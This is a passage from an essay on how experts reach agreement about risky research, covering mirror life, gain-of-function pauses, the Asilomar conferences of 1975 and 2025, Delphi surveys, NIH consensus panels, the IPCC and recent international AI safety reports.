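Nobody has a stake in the mirror organism itself, so in that respect it is still early to seek agreement. But people do have stakes in the research that leads towards it, and agreement on limits there is already getting late. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists may want to protect their own work even if it would make mirror bacteria possible, and Oehm says that some of the potential lines are being eroded now. An organizer who waits for the whole technology to mature could find that the research that needs limiting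 is already entrenched and hard to restrict, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma.

One proposal from the Washington workshop is to set "evidence gates", scientific milestones at which work has to stop for a review. People who disagree about the mirror ribosome could agree to a review before anyone makes one, without settling whether anyone eventually should. They would still have to define the milestone precisely and decide who would do the review. At the National Academies workshop, one participant thought it was still too early to identify any measures for reducing the risk.

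### Seeking agreement late: more dangerous pathogens

The public argument over experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research, began after such experiments had been done. In 2011 the public learned that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals publishing the work to leave out details, then withdrew the request, and both papers appeared in 2012. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause, but it lasted about a year.

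In July 2014, after a series of accidents in US government laboratories, two groups of scientists published opposing statements. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until the risks and benefits had been objectively assessed. Scientists for Science, whose signatories included many virologists, replied that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely and that the work was essential for preventing disease. Both lists included eminent scientists, so a politician who saw only one could easily have thought that the experts agreed.

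That October the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, written while the pause was in force, cites it as an example of how strongly governments can control research. The pause worked as a means of control, but it did not bring the two sides together. The government lifted it in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of the riskiest proposals. In 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy.

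The power to stop an activity is thus separate from the ability to agree about it, although people usually describe Collingridge's dilemma as if control were a single problem. A funding agency can impose a pause on people who think it unjustified, but if they remain unconvinced, the pause lasts only as long as the government that wants it, and so fails the test of continued support.

Laboratories had more to lose here. A virologist whose grant stops may have to let staff go, and doctoral students may lose years of work, whereas the scientists who hoped to make mirror cells gave up a project that was at least a decade from success. The cases also differ in their expected benefits, which may matter more than timing. Supporters of the pathogen experiments believe that they help with vaccines and with spotting dangerous strains in nature, so they think a ban would lead to deaths. Oehm considers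 the mirror-life debate easier than most because the benefits come mainly from mirror molecules, which are not very dangerous, rather than from the dangerous mirror bacteria. If scientists had met in 2005 to discuss experiments on bird flu, before anyone's grant depended on them, they might still have disagreed about the benefits.

An organizer can roughly gauge how hard an agreement will be to reach by asking who would lose a grant, a product or a job if it took effect tomorrow, and whether they could get what they want in another way. For mirror bacteria, almost nobody would lose any of these, and those who did could mostly get what they want in another way. The answers are already less favorable for the mirror ribosome.

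### The objection that early agreement is speculation

Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, so every claim about its behavior is an inference. The biochemist David Perrin thinks the evidence for immune evasion is weak, and points to animal studies in which short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses. Perrin also argues that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells, and expects the organisms to be less of a threat than drug-resistant germs. David Bikard of the Institut Pasteur thinks the natural environment could be toxic to mirror bacteria. Speakers at the National Academies workshop said that significant evidence was missing and that experts held varied views about the threat.

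The reply is that the stakes can justify abstaining despite the uncertainty. If creating the organism would bring a benefit B and carries a probability p of a harm H, abstaining is better whenever p × H is greater than B. When the harm is a million times the benefit, a probability above one in a million is enough to justify abstaining. Getting direct proof of the danger would require building the organism, which Relman and others reject because it would turn a hypothetical danger into a real one. Abstaining also fits Collingridge's own advice to keep options open and prefer reversible decisions. A funder can lift a ban next year, but it may be impossible to recall a bacterium that has spread.

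On its own, this argument could justify banning almost anything, because anyone can imagine a large enough harm. Liebert and Schmidt similarly worry that taking Collingridge's criteria seriously could mean developing no new technologies at all. A warning therefore needs a specific mechanism that critics can challenge. The mirror-life paper describes one, and its authors asked other scientists to look for mistakes. Oehm says they had hoped for an error but none has turned up, though Perrin would presumably disagree.

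The reply also depends on B being small. B does seem small for a mirror organism, and on present evidence that justifies agreeing not to build one. The reply is much less convincing for a mirror ribosome, which has real uses and is still some steps away from the danger, so the missing evidence matters more in that case.

Uncertainty could also cause trouble later. If the agreement holds, nobody will see the disaster it prevented, and researchers who were students in 2024 may wonder why they have to respect it. Some of the evidence they would want can be gathered without creating the organism. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where Fady works, is among the organizations offering grants to study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. The results could strengthen the case for the ban or show that Perrin was right.

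## Running an expert conference: Asilomar in 1975 and 2025

Once people decide that the time is right, they still need a way to reach agreement. Scientists often hold a conference that ends with a joint statement, usually modeled on the February 1975 meeting at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. That meeting was about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms.

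### The pause

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, called him to object, and Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment. Two years later Herbert Boyer told a conference about an enzyme that made it much easier to join DNA from any two organisms. Members of the audience asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy gave the job to Berg.

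As Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg met with six other scientists for a day in April 1974, and in July they published a letter. In it, they asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment: those that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. According to Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, the group disagreed about a third kind, which put animal DNA into bacteria. They therefore asked scientists only to weigh those experiments carefully. They also called for an international meeting early in 1975.

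Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports that everybody observed the pause, although some scientists disagreed with it. The signers had stopped first, including Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose work had prompted the worry. The pause covered only some experiments, and anyone who disliked it could expect a chance within months to argue for ending it. Others added pressure. One company shipped its enzymes with a notice forbidding customers to use them for the deferred experiments, and Britain's Medical Research Council essentially banned those experiments.

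### Invitations and working papers

The organizers invited people who did this research or planned to, and others who could help judge the hazards. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) lists 155 participants: 83 from US institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. The journalists had to hold their stories until the conference ended, which presumably made it easier for scientists to change their minds in public.

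Three working groups drafted papers before the conference. One covered bacteria and their viruses and plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another), one covered animal viruses, and one covered DNA from animals and other complex organisms. When choosing the chairs, the organizers considered their interests as well as their knowledge. Donald Brown wanted to do some of the experiments but was prepared to accept that others might be too risky. Aaron Shatkin knew about tumor viruses but was not working on them at the time.

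The preparation was uneven. Richard Novick's plasmid group wrote a long report that sorted experiments into six classes, the last of which nobody should attempt for the time being. Shatkin's virus group misunderstood the schedule and wrote its two pages after dinner on the night before the conference. Most of the group thought that existing guidelines for tumor viruses would generally be enough. Andrew Lewis, who had worried for years about hybrid viruses in his own laboratory, attached his own minority report, asking researchers to wait until they had safer organisms. A day later the whole group signed an amended report that moved closer to his position.

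The sharpest critics of the research were absent. Roger Dworkin, one of four lawyers at the meeting, described this as a boycott in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978). According to Peterson, however, the organizers invited Jonathan Beckwith of the activist group Science for the People, and when he could not come, they turned down the junior colleague he suggested because they wanted senior scientists. The group instead sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate this field wisely on their own, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. Either way, the near-unanimity at the end is weak evidence of what these critics would have accepted.

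### Narrowing the question

Much of the earlier debate about genetics had concerned the ethics of altering human beings, as the history *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes. The organizers excluded that subject from Asilomar, along with military uses. They also set aside whether anyone should do recombinant DNA research at all, and limited the discussion to how to do it safely in a laboratory.

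Narrowing a question in this way can help people reach agreement. People who would never agree about altering human embryos may still agree that a new bacterium should not escape the laboratory. A narrow question also keeps the discussion closer to what the participants know, and they have some hope of answering it in three and a half days.

But whoever narrows the question also decides which objections participants will discuss. The other objections stay unanswered, and some may bear on the narrow question too. Biological weapons, for example, seemed largely settled in 1975 because states had recently signed a treaty banning them, but some states turned out to have defied it, as the biologist Yousif Shamoo points out in Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Airlocks can prevent accidental escapes, but they can't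 stop a government from releasing an organism deliberately.

### Matching containment to risk

Even on the narrow question, the participants disagreed about how dangerous the experiments were, and nobody could find out without doing some of them. According to Berg, quoted by Peterson, the debate turned around because of a proposal to estimate the risk of each type of experiment and require stricter precautions for riskier ones.

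The proposal replaced a yes-or-no question about the whole field with many smaller questions. People who thought most of the work harmless could accept airlocks for the riskiest experiments, and people who were more worried could let the least risky ones go ahead. They could also agree that containment should match the estimated risk while still disagreeing about the estimates.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, championed a second idea, biological containment. Researchers would deliberately weaken the bacteria and viruses they used, so that any that escaped the laboratory should die. This made the bargain cheaper for everyone, because a researcher with a safer organism might not need such an elaborate building. One group of participants liked the idea so much that they stayed up on the second night and had a design for a safer virus by morning.

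The organizers set out the result in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975).

| Level | Example of an experiment | Main physical precautions, each level adding to the last | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection | Ordinary ones |
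| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes, where no added danger is apparent | No sucking up liquids by mouth; only laboratory staff may enter; safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets | Existing ones, until safer ones become available |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves; filters on vacuum lines; air pressure kept low so that air flows inward | Ones much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
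| High | Work that could produce an organism causing severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks; showers and changes of clothing; treatment of exhaust air and waste | Weakened ones that have passed rigorous tests |
| Deferred | Copying DNA from highly dangerous germs or genes for toxins; growing more than 10 liters of an organism that makes a harmful product | None is sufficient yet | None is safe enough yet |

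The precautions are close to rules as this reference defines them, because an inspector can check whether a laboratory has an airlock. Deciding which level an experiment belonged to still took judgement, and the organizers admitted that the first estimates would be "difficult and intuitive".

The lower levels required little more than good habits, although some were new to the field. Many molecular biologists had only basic training in handling germs, and some still drew up cultures by mouth through a tube with a cotton plug. The upper levels were expensive. Berg had already spent tens of thousands of dollars on changes to his laboratory and would have needed to spend more.

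### The last night and the last morning

On the third evening the lawyers spoke. Dworkin explained that the scientists might have to pay damages if their work injured anyone, and that the Department of Labor might regulate their laboratories. These were elementary points of law, but they frightened the audience. Several organizers told him the next day that the session had strongly influenced their draft.

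They wrote that draft overnight. The participants received the 2,500-word text at 8:30 on the last morning, began to discuss it at 9:00 and had to finish by noon. Nobody had set a rule for how the group would make decisions. The organizers had been wary of promising a vote while they were unsure how it would go, and Berg said he preferred something more informal. Brenner then asked for a show of hands on whether work should resume with appropriate safeguards, and an overwhelming majority agreed. The participants continued through the draft section by section. They voted on some points, and Berg declared general agreement on others.

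People proposed amendments faster than anyone could write them down. When participants objected to the wording, the organizers answered that the statement was not a legal document. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg complained that the organizers were railroading the meeting, and Cohen protested that he could not support a text he had not seen in its final form. Four or five people raised their hands against the statement as a whole, including Lederberg, Cohen and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter. If everyone except the journalists voted, the opponents made up less than 4% of the voters.

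The majority was so large partly because participants expected that without an agreement, the pause would probably continue and outsiders might write the rules. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, had warned at the start that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. The vote therefore shows that they could accept the statement, but it is weaker evidence that they thought its risk estimates were right. Novick's report had included calculations suggesting that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to become dangerous, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. Participants at a 1977 meeting used similar reasoning to dismiss that danger.

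The participants never reached the section on monitoring compliance. The organizers, who had permission to redraft the statement afterwards, left that section out because nobody had discussed it and it mainly suited American institutions. They sent the Academy a possible model for monitoring as an appendix to their own report. The published statement therefore included some detailed instructions for laboratories but didn't specify who would check that they were followed.

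### Into the NIH guidelines, and out again

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had been the conference's main funder and had sent an observer to the planning meeting. NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone else, but few American researchers in this field could do without its grants.

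Turning the statement into full guidelines took another sixteen months. In the summer of 1975 the committee produced a draft that many scientists thought weaker than what they had agreed on at Asilomar. Berg objected, and 48 biologists at another meeting signed a letter of protest. The committee tightened the draft in December. Donald Fredrickson, by then the director of NIH, also put the draft before a second committee that included ethicists, a judge and two students, and invited comments from the public. NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976.

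Public controversy continued nonetheless. Members of Congress introduced several bills, but none passed. Some towns added their own rules, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a citizens' board held hearings. These rules did less damage to research than many scientists had feared. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry establish itself there.

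Meanwhile, workshops in 1977 and 1978 generally concluded that the worst fears would not come true, and no organisms were known to have escaped. NIH first relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, then moved more and more experiments into lower categories. By 2015, Grace writes, the guidelines placed few constraints on this research.

### The four tests

The agreement kept good support among scientists, at least while it was strict. The protest against the weak draft is good evidence of this, since the scientists who signed the protest were asking for tighter limits on their own field. Some scientists defected, most prominently Watson, who was calling for an end to the pause by the second day of the conference.

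Scientists' compliance with the pause is more impressive than their compliance with the guidelines. They had something to gain by breaking the pause, and for most of them no law or funding condition prohibited it. Once NIH made the guidelines a condition of its grants, laboratories may have followed them to protect their income. NIH also had too few staff to check on laboratories itself and relied on university committees.

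No breach of the pause is known, so the pause doesn't show how people would have responded to one. The reaction to the draft gives some indication, because when scientists believed that a committee was departing from the agreement, they said so publicly, and the committee gave way.

The agreement's greatest strength was that it could be revised in an orderly way. The Asilomar statement had said that protection should be strictest at the beginning and change as knowledge improved, so NIH was doing what the participants had asked for when it relaxed its rules. It also published the proposed changes and answered the comments it received. But almost all of the later revisions gave researchers more freedom, which most of them wanted. If the research had proved more dangerous than expected, NIH would have had to close working laboratories, and nobody knows how well the procedure would have worked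 then.

### Critics, and Berg's defense

Dworkin admired the scientists' restraint but did not think others should copy the conference. He argued that the consensus was partly an illusion because the dissenters had stayed away. Scientists who write the rules for scientists can also be accused of protecting their own interests, and they have no good way to refute the accusation even if they act in good faith. His most serious objection was that even this early meeting came too late. By 1975 the technique existed and had caused so much excitement that forgoing the research entirely was no longer a real option.

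Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the politics of science, makes a broader criticism in a 2025 essay in *Science*, excerpted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility*. He thinks scientific self-regulation can win the public's acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but eventually breeds distrust. Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, another scholar of science and politics, have also argued that self-regulation leaves governments reacting to technologies that scientists have already chosen. Events after 1975 partly support the critics. The conference produced consensus among experts but not among the public, and about five years of hearings, bills and recriminations followed. But it is hard to say how much of that a more open conference would have prevented, since the public would have learned of the same frightening possibilities.

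Berg defended the meeting in *Nature* in 2008, pointing out that the scientists doing the work had raised the alarm, not politicians, journalists or religious groups. He thought the conference also opened "an exceptional era for science and for the public discussion of science policy". His defense is a reasonable answer to the charge of secrecy, because the organizers invited reporters and published their conclusions. It is less convincing as an answer to Hurlbut, who complains that the public could discuss the question only after scientists had framed it.

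Berg himself doubted that such a meeting could succeed again, as InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* notes. The virologist Michael Imperiale gave Michigan Public (2025) some reasons. So few people could do this work in the early 1970s that they could more or less control it among themselves, but the tools are now cheap and widely available. He has also come to believe that researchers should not be the only ones with a say.

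### 2025: many texts instead of one

In February 2025, about 300 people came to Asilomar for a meeting called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. In response to criticisms of the 1975 meeting, the organizers invited social scientists, artists, officials, Indigenous organizations and many young researchers, and put weapons on the agenda. The five themes were pathogens and weapons, AI, synthetic cells (including mirror life), the release of engineered organisms into the environment, and the future of the field. The historian Matthew Cobb wrote in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, published in the Los Angeles Review of Books, that too much was going on for any one person to capture.

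The meeting ended without a statement. Over the next three months, participants drafted, revised and endorsed separate texts called entreaties, 27 of which passed. Each needed support from at least a tenth of the attendees, or about 30 people, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*.

This is a very low threshold for a consensus. A text could pass with nine in ten attendees opposed or indifferent, and two texts that contradicted each other could both pass. Some texts had much more support than they needed. More than 100 researchers, for example, endorsed controls on data that could help AI models design biological weapons. But "endorsed at Asilomar" could mean 30 names or well over 100, so readers have to check the list of signatories to learn how much support a text had.

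An advantage of the low threshold was that nobody had to weaken a proposal to make it acceptable to the whole meeting, and minority views got into print, unlike in the open letter of 1975. The entreaties are therefore probably a better record of what the participants thought than one joint statement would have been. Some are much easier to act on than others. The entreaty on AI suggests sorting models into levels of access to data, much as the 1975 statement sorted experiments, and other researchers have since proposed a scheme with five levels. *On Trust* (Kong, 2025) describes the fellowship that grew up among the participants, which an agency could hardly turn into a rule.

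An incident raised in one of the AI discussions shows why a bargain like that of 1975 would be harder to reach now. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of its publication, a user had added such data and posted the new version online. In 1974, a few dozen laboratories could make a pause work by joining it, but a single outsider was able to undo the Evo 2 developers' precaution.

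### Promises and requests

In *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (Making Science Public, August 2026), Brigitte Nerlich, who studies how people talk about science, argues that the scientists of 1975 promised not to go ahead without containment. NIH could make that promise binding on the whole field. The 2025 meeting produced entreaties, and its archive defines an entreaty as "a humble but urgent request for engagement". The signers of an entreaty have not committed themselves to anything, so in Nerlich's view a regulator has nothing comparable to turn into a rule.

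The distinction is useful, but I would not put all the weight on it.

The published statement of 1975 was mostly a list of things that scientists "should" do, offered as a guide until their governments had rules. The 1974 letter was a clearer promise, because its signers stopped their own experiments. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, and NIH did. A regulator can therefore act on a specific request if it is willing to. In 1975 NIH, a funding agency, had a committee ready to receive the conference's results the next day, whereas many of the 2025 entreaties are addressed to the field in general or to "future stakeholders".

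Unlike a request, a promise still gives some protection while officials are deciding, as the pause did for seven months. It also shows them that the people a rule would burden are willing to accept it.

In *Trends in Biotechnology*, Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt try to make the 27 texts easier to use by sorting them into six groups (regulation, governance, release, data, research and community) and reconciling positions that do not obviously agree. Nerlich welcomes their acceptance of disagreement, but thinks that so many separate voices are hard to hold to account. A regulator could use the groups to find proposals on a subject, but would still need to ask the signers which proposals they were prepared to follow themselves. Until the signers say so, the compliance test can measure little, because a scientist who endorsed controls on dangerous data and then published such data would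 look inconsistent but would not have broken a promise.

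## Combining expert judgement through survey rounds and standing panels

At Asilomar in 1975, scientists had one morning to discuss a text that most of them had never seen. Slower ways to combine expert judgement include questioning experts separately over several rounds, asking a neutral panel to hear the specialists and decide, and keeping a panel going for years so that it can review the literature and correct its own mistakes. Each method produces a statement of what experts think, and the strength of that statement as evidence depends on why they agreed.

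### The Delphi method

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND in the early 1950s. In an early experiment, they asked seven experts to imagine being Soviet planners and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The experts answered a series of questionnaires and never debated face to face. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs at first and from 167 to 360 by the end.

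A present-day Delphi study usually works like this:

1. The organizer chooses the experts, writes the questions and fixes a stopping rule.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The organizer sends everyone a summary of the answers, typically the median and the spread, along with the reasons but without names.
4. The experts answer again. They can change their minds or stay put, and those far from the middle often have to explain why.
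5. The organizer repeats steps 3 and 4 until the stopping rule applies.

An organizer who sets no rule in advance can keep asking until people agree, or pick a threshold that the results already pass. Diamond and colleagues, who reviewed 100 Delphi studies in 2014, found that 98 set out to assess consensus but only 64 had defined it beforehand. Among studies that used a percentage, the typical threshold was 75% agreement. It is probably better to stop when the answers stop changing, whether or not people agree. A stable 60 to 40 split is itself a result, and further rounds would mostly wear down the minority.

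Anonymity keeps experts from deferring to the most famous person in the group, but the summary they receive between rounds still shows them what the majority thinks. In a study from around 1970, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant asked people to rate possible goals for a school of education and included a bogus one. Participants at first rated it below average. The researchers then told them, falsely, that the group had rated it highly, and in the next round they rated it well above average. They had seen no new argument or evidence, so they were conforming to what they thought was the group's view.

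Delphi surveys can improve accuracy even when experts conform to the group. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the experiments found that Delphi groups gave more accurate answers than a simple pooling of individual judgements in 12 of 16 comparisons. One plausible reason is that people who know little have the most reason to change their answers, so following the group can improve the average. But conformity also narrows the spread of answers, which makes the group look more certain than its members were when they answered alone. Rowe and Wright advise organizers to share the experts' reasons as well as their numbers. Organizers should also publish the first-round answers, because those are the only ones the experts gave independently of the group.

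### The NIH consensus conferences

NIH, which had turned the Asilomar statement into guidelines, began holding consensus development conferences in 1977 to tell doctors which treatments and tests worked. It chose panels of about a dozen people who had no financial stake in the question and had not publicly taken sides on it. At Asilomar, by contrast, the scientists who wanted to do the experiments wrote the rules for those experiments.

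For about a day and a half, specialists presented the evidence in an open meeting and took questions. The panel then withdrew to write its statement, often working late into the night. On the last morning it presented the draft to the audience, listened to comments, made changes and held a press conference. In the program's later years, the panel also received a systematic review of the published studies before the conference.

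The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues in *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015) that most of these conferences came too late to settle anything. In 1994, for example, an NIH panel recommended antibiotics for stomach ulcers caused by bacteria, but clinical trials had already convinced the researchers. Solomon thinks a conference could help resolve a dispute only after enough evidence has come in and before specialists have made up their minds, and that NIH usually missed that period. On this view, the panels were mainly announcing an existing consensus to practicing doctors. They may not have done that well either, since a 1987 study led by Jacqueline Kosecoff found that the conferences had mostly failed to change what doctors did.

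NIH did sometimes take up a question that was still open. In January 1997 a panel considered whether women in their forties should have regular mammograms, and concluded that the evidence did not justify recommending them to all women of that age. Two members added a minority report. The US Senate voted 98 to 0 for a resolution in favor of screening, and within about two months the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, was recommending it. The panel had followed the same procedure as earlier panels, but many specialists disagreed with its reading of the evidence, and its neutrality did not persuade them.

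Timing also affected how long the statements lasted. Each panel disbanded after its conference, so nobody was responsible for amending its statement when new trials came out. NIH eventually labelled statements more than five years old as being of historical interest only. It ended the program in 2013, when many other organizations were already reviewing medical evidence.

### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

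The United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess the research on climate change. It has produced six full assessments, each taking several years. For each assessment, governments first agree on an outline. Governments and organizations then nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists selects authors based on their expertise and a balance of region, sex and discipline.

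IPCC authors write a first draft, which outside experts review, and a second draft, which experts and governments both review. They must respond to every comment, and the 2021 volume on physical science received more than 78,000. As Rishi Bommasani explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, the authors settle disagreements by discussion, not by vote. If they cannot agree, they can describe the competing interpretations or use fixed terms for uncertainty, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%.

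The last step is to approve the Summary for Policymakers, a short text that most officials read instead of the full report. Government delegates and lead authors go through it line by line in a meeting that lasts about a week. A sentence stays in only if no government objects, and the authors can veto any change that the underlying chapters do not support. In 1995 delegates argued over how strongly to describe human influence on the climate before they accepted the word "discernible".

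One criticism of this procedure is that governments soften the findings. In 2014 they deleted summary figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because such groupings could affect later negotiations over who should cut emissions. The scientists' veto could not prevent this because it only stops governments from adding false statements. The figures remained in the full report.

The other criticism is that the authors themselves narrow the findings by focusing on what they can agree on. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because the authors thought it was too poorly understood to quantify. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *Science* that year that the search for consensus had obscured a serious possibility. The IPCC has since changed its practice.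 Its 2021 report gave a likely range and added that, with very high emissions, a rise approaching two meters by 2100 could not be ruled out.

Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to dispute a sentence a year after accepting it in public, an advantage that critics tend to underrate. Bommasani notes that governments are not supposed to reopen the approved summary in the UN climate talks. Approval also makes the findings common knowledge among the negotiators. Governments would probably not treat a report as settled if scientists had simply handed it to them, though they gave great weight to the ozone assessments, whose summaries the scientists wrote themselves.

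### When agreement is evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time and votes independently of the others. With three voters, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than one voter alone. The advantage grows with the size of the group.

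| Number of independent judges | Majority is right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The last column shows that adding judges makes things worse if they tend to be wrong, for example because they all rely on a misleading kind of test.

Independence matters just as much. Suppose the eleven judges belong to three schools of thought, with five, three and three members, and everyone in a school votes the same way. Any two schools can outvote the third, so the majority is right about 65% of the time, the same as with three people, instead of 75%. If one school had six members, it would win every vote, and the group would be right only 60% of the time.

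The loss is greater when the vote is unanimous, which is what people usually mean when they say that experts agree. Suppose both answers were equally likely beforehand and all eleven judges choose the same one. If they judged independently, each vote multiplies the odds that they are right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so eleven votes bring the odds to about 86 to 1. If they belong to three schools, the odds are only about 3.4 to 1. An outsider who sees eleven signatures cannot tell which case applies.

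Real experts are never fully independent, since they read the same papers and often had the same teachers. The philosopher Boaz Miller therefore suggests looking at what best explains an agreement. In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), Miller argues that shared knowledge is the likely explanation when three conditions hold:

- the experts mean the same thing by their terms and accept the same standards of evidence;
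- different kinds of evidence appear to point to the same conclusion;
- the people who agree are socially diverse, so that a shared interest or background is unlikely to account for it.

If a condition isn't met, the experts may still be right, but an outsider has less reason to think so. For instance, studies funded by drug companies might all favor a drug and be correct, but the shared funding could also explain why they agree.

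### Reporting dissent

John Beatty and Alfred Moore argue in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that panels that push for unanimity may make their reports less credible. Some disagreement among forty specialists is normal on a hard question, so outsiders may reasonably suspect that the members of a unanimous panel concealed theirs. Beatty had earlier described how geneticists who advised the US government on radiation in the 1950s hid their differences to speak with authority.

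Beatty and Moore propose that a panel adopt a position its members are willing to let stand as the group's, even if some of them think it is wrong, and record the disagreement. If the dissenters still disagree but accept that the panel heard them out and that the position is a fair one for it to take, that gives outsiders evidence that the discussion was open.

Opponents of a rule do quote a panel's dissenters, which is the practical objection to publishing dissent. A vague sentence such as "some experts disagree" makes this easier, because readers cannot tell whether the panel split 38 to 2 or 20 to 20. Publishing the numbers and the reasons would limit the damage. Hiding a split is also risky, because one member can reveal it later and make the rest of the report look dishonest.

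### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the first international assessment of AI safety at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote in the foreword to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) that the UK government, which supported the work, had agreed to give the scientists complete independence. The scientists have since published full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update issued in November, covers technical safeguards.

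Thirty governments, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated an advisory panel for the first full report. The members listed in *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) are a mixture of academics and officials, including Canada's chief science adviser. For the 2026 edition, the panel gave only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy (Bengio, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The countries have not approved the report's sentences in the way that governments approve an IPCC summary, although people sometimes describe the report as backed by some thirty countries.

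The writers have been open about disagreement. The 2025 report said that opinion varied greatly on whether people might lose control of AI: "Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* reproduces the passage. Beatty and Moore would presumably approve of this openness, but the passage doesn't show how many experts hold each view, which a Delphi study could have roughly estimated.

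### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The organizers based a draft on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas by companies, governments and academics, then revised it over several rounds of comments. They describe the result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus". A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, produced an updated version.

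The rounds of comments resemble a Delphi study, but without the anonymity or a stated threshold for consensus. On its page about the 2025 document, the Singapore Conference on AI says the aim is to "demonstrate substantial consensus". People with that aim tend to leave out whatever participants cannot agree on, so the text is better evidence of what they do agree on than of how much they agree overall.

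The contributors in 2026 nonetheless included people who rarely sign the same document, among them staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei and officials from several governments. They could agree partly because the organizers, like those at Asilomar, had chosen a narrow subject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers technical research and excludes policy. It also identifies "areas of mutual interest", meaning work that competitors can share without giving up much, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information. Research on how to test AI models threatens almost nobody's product or job. The agreement may help funders choose projects, but it is little evidence that the same companies would accept a rule that delayed a release.

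The 2026 meeting moved somewhat closer to practice with a companion report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The report sets out ten principles, including that an agent should have no more access than it needs and that people should be able to interrupt it. The contributors concede that the evidence and tools behind these principles vary a lot in maturity.

### The UN's scientific panel

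The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, no more than two from any country, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. They serve as individuals, and neither the UN nor any government reviews or approves their findings. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI.

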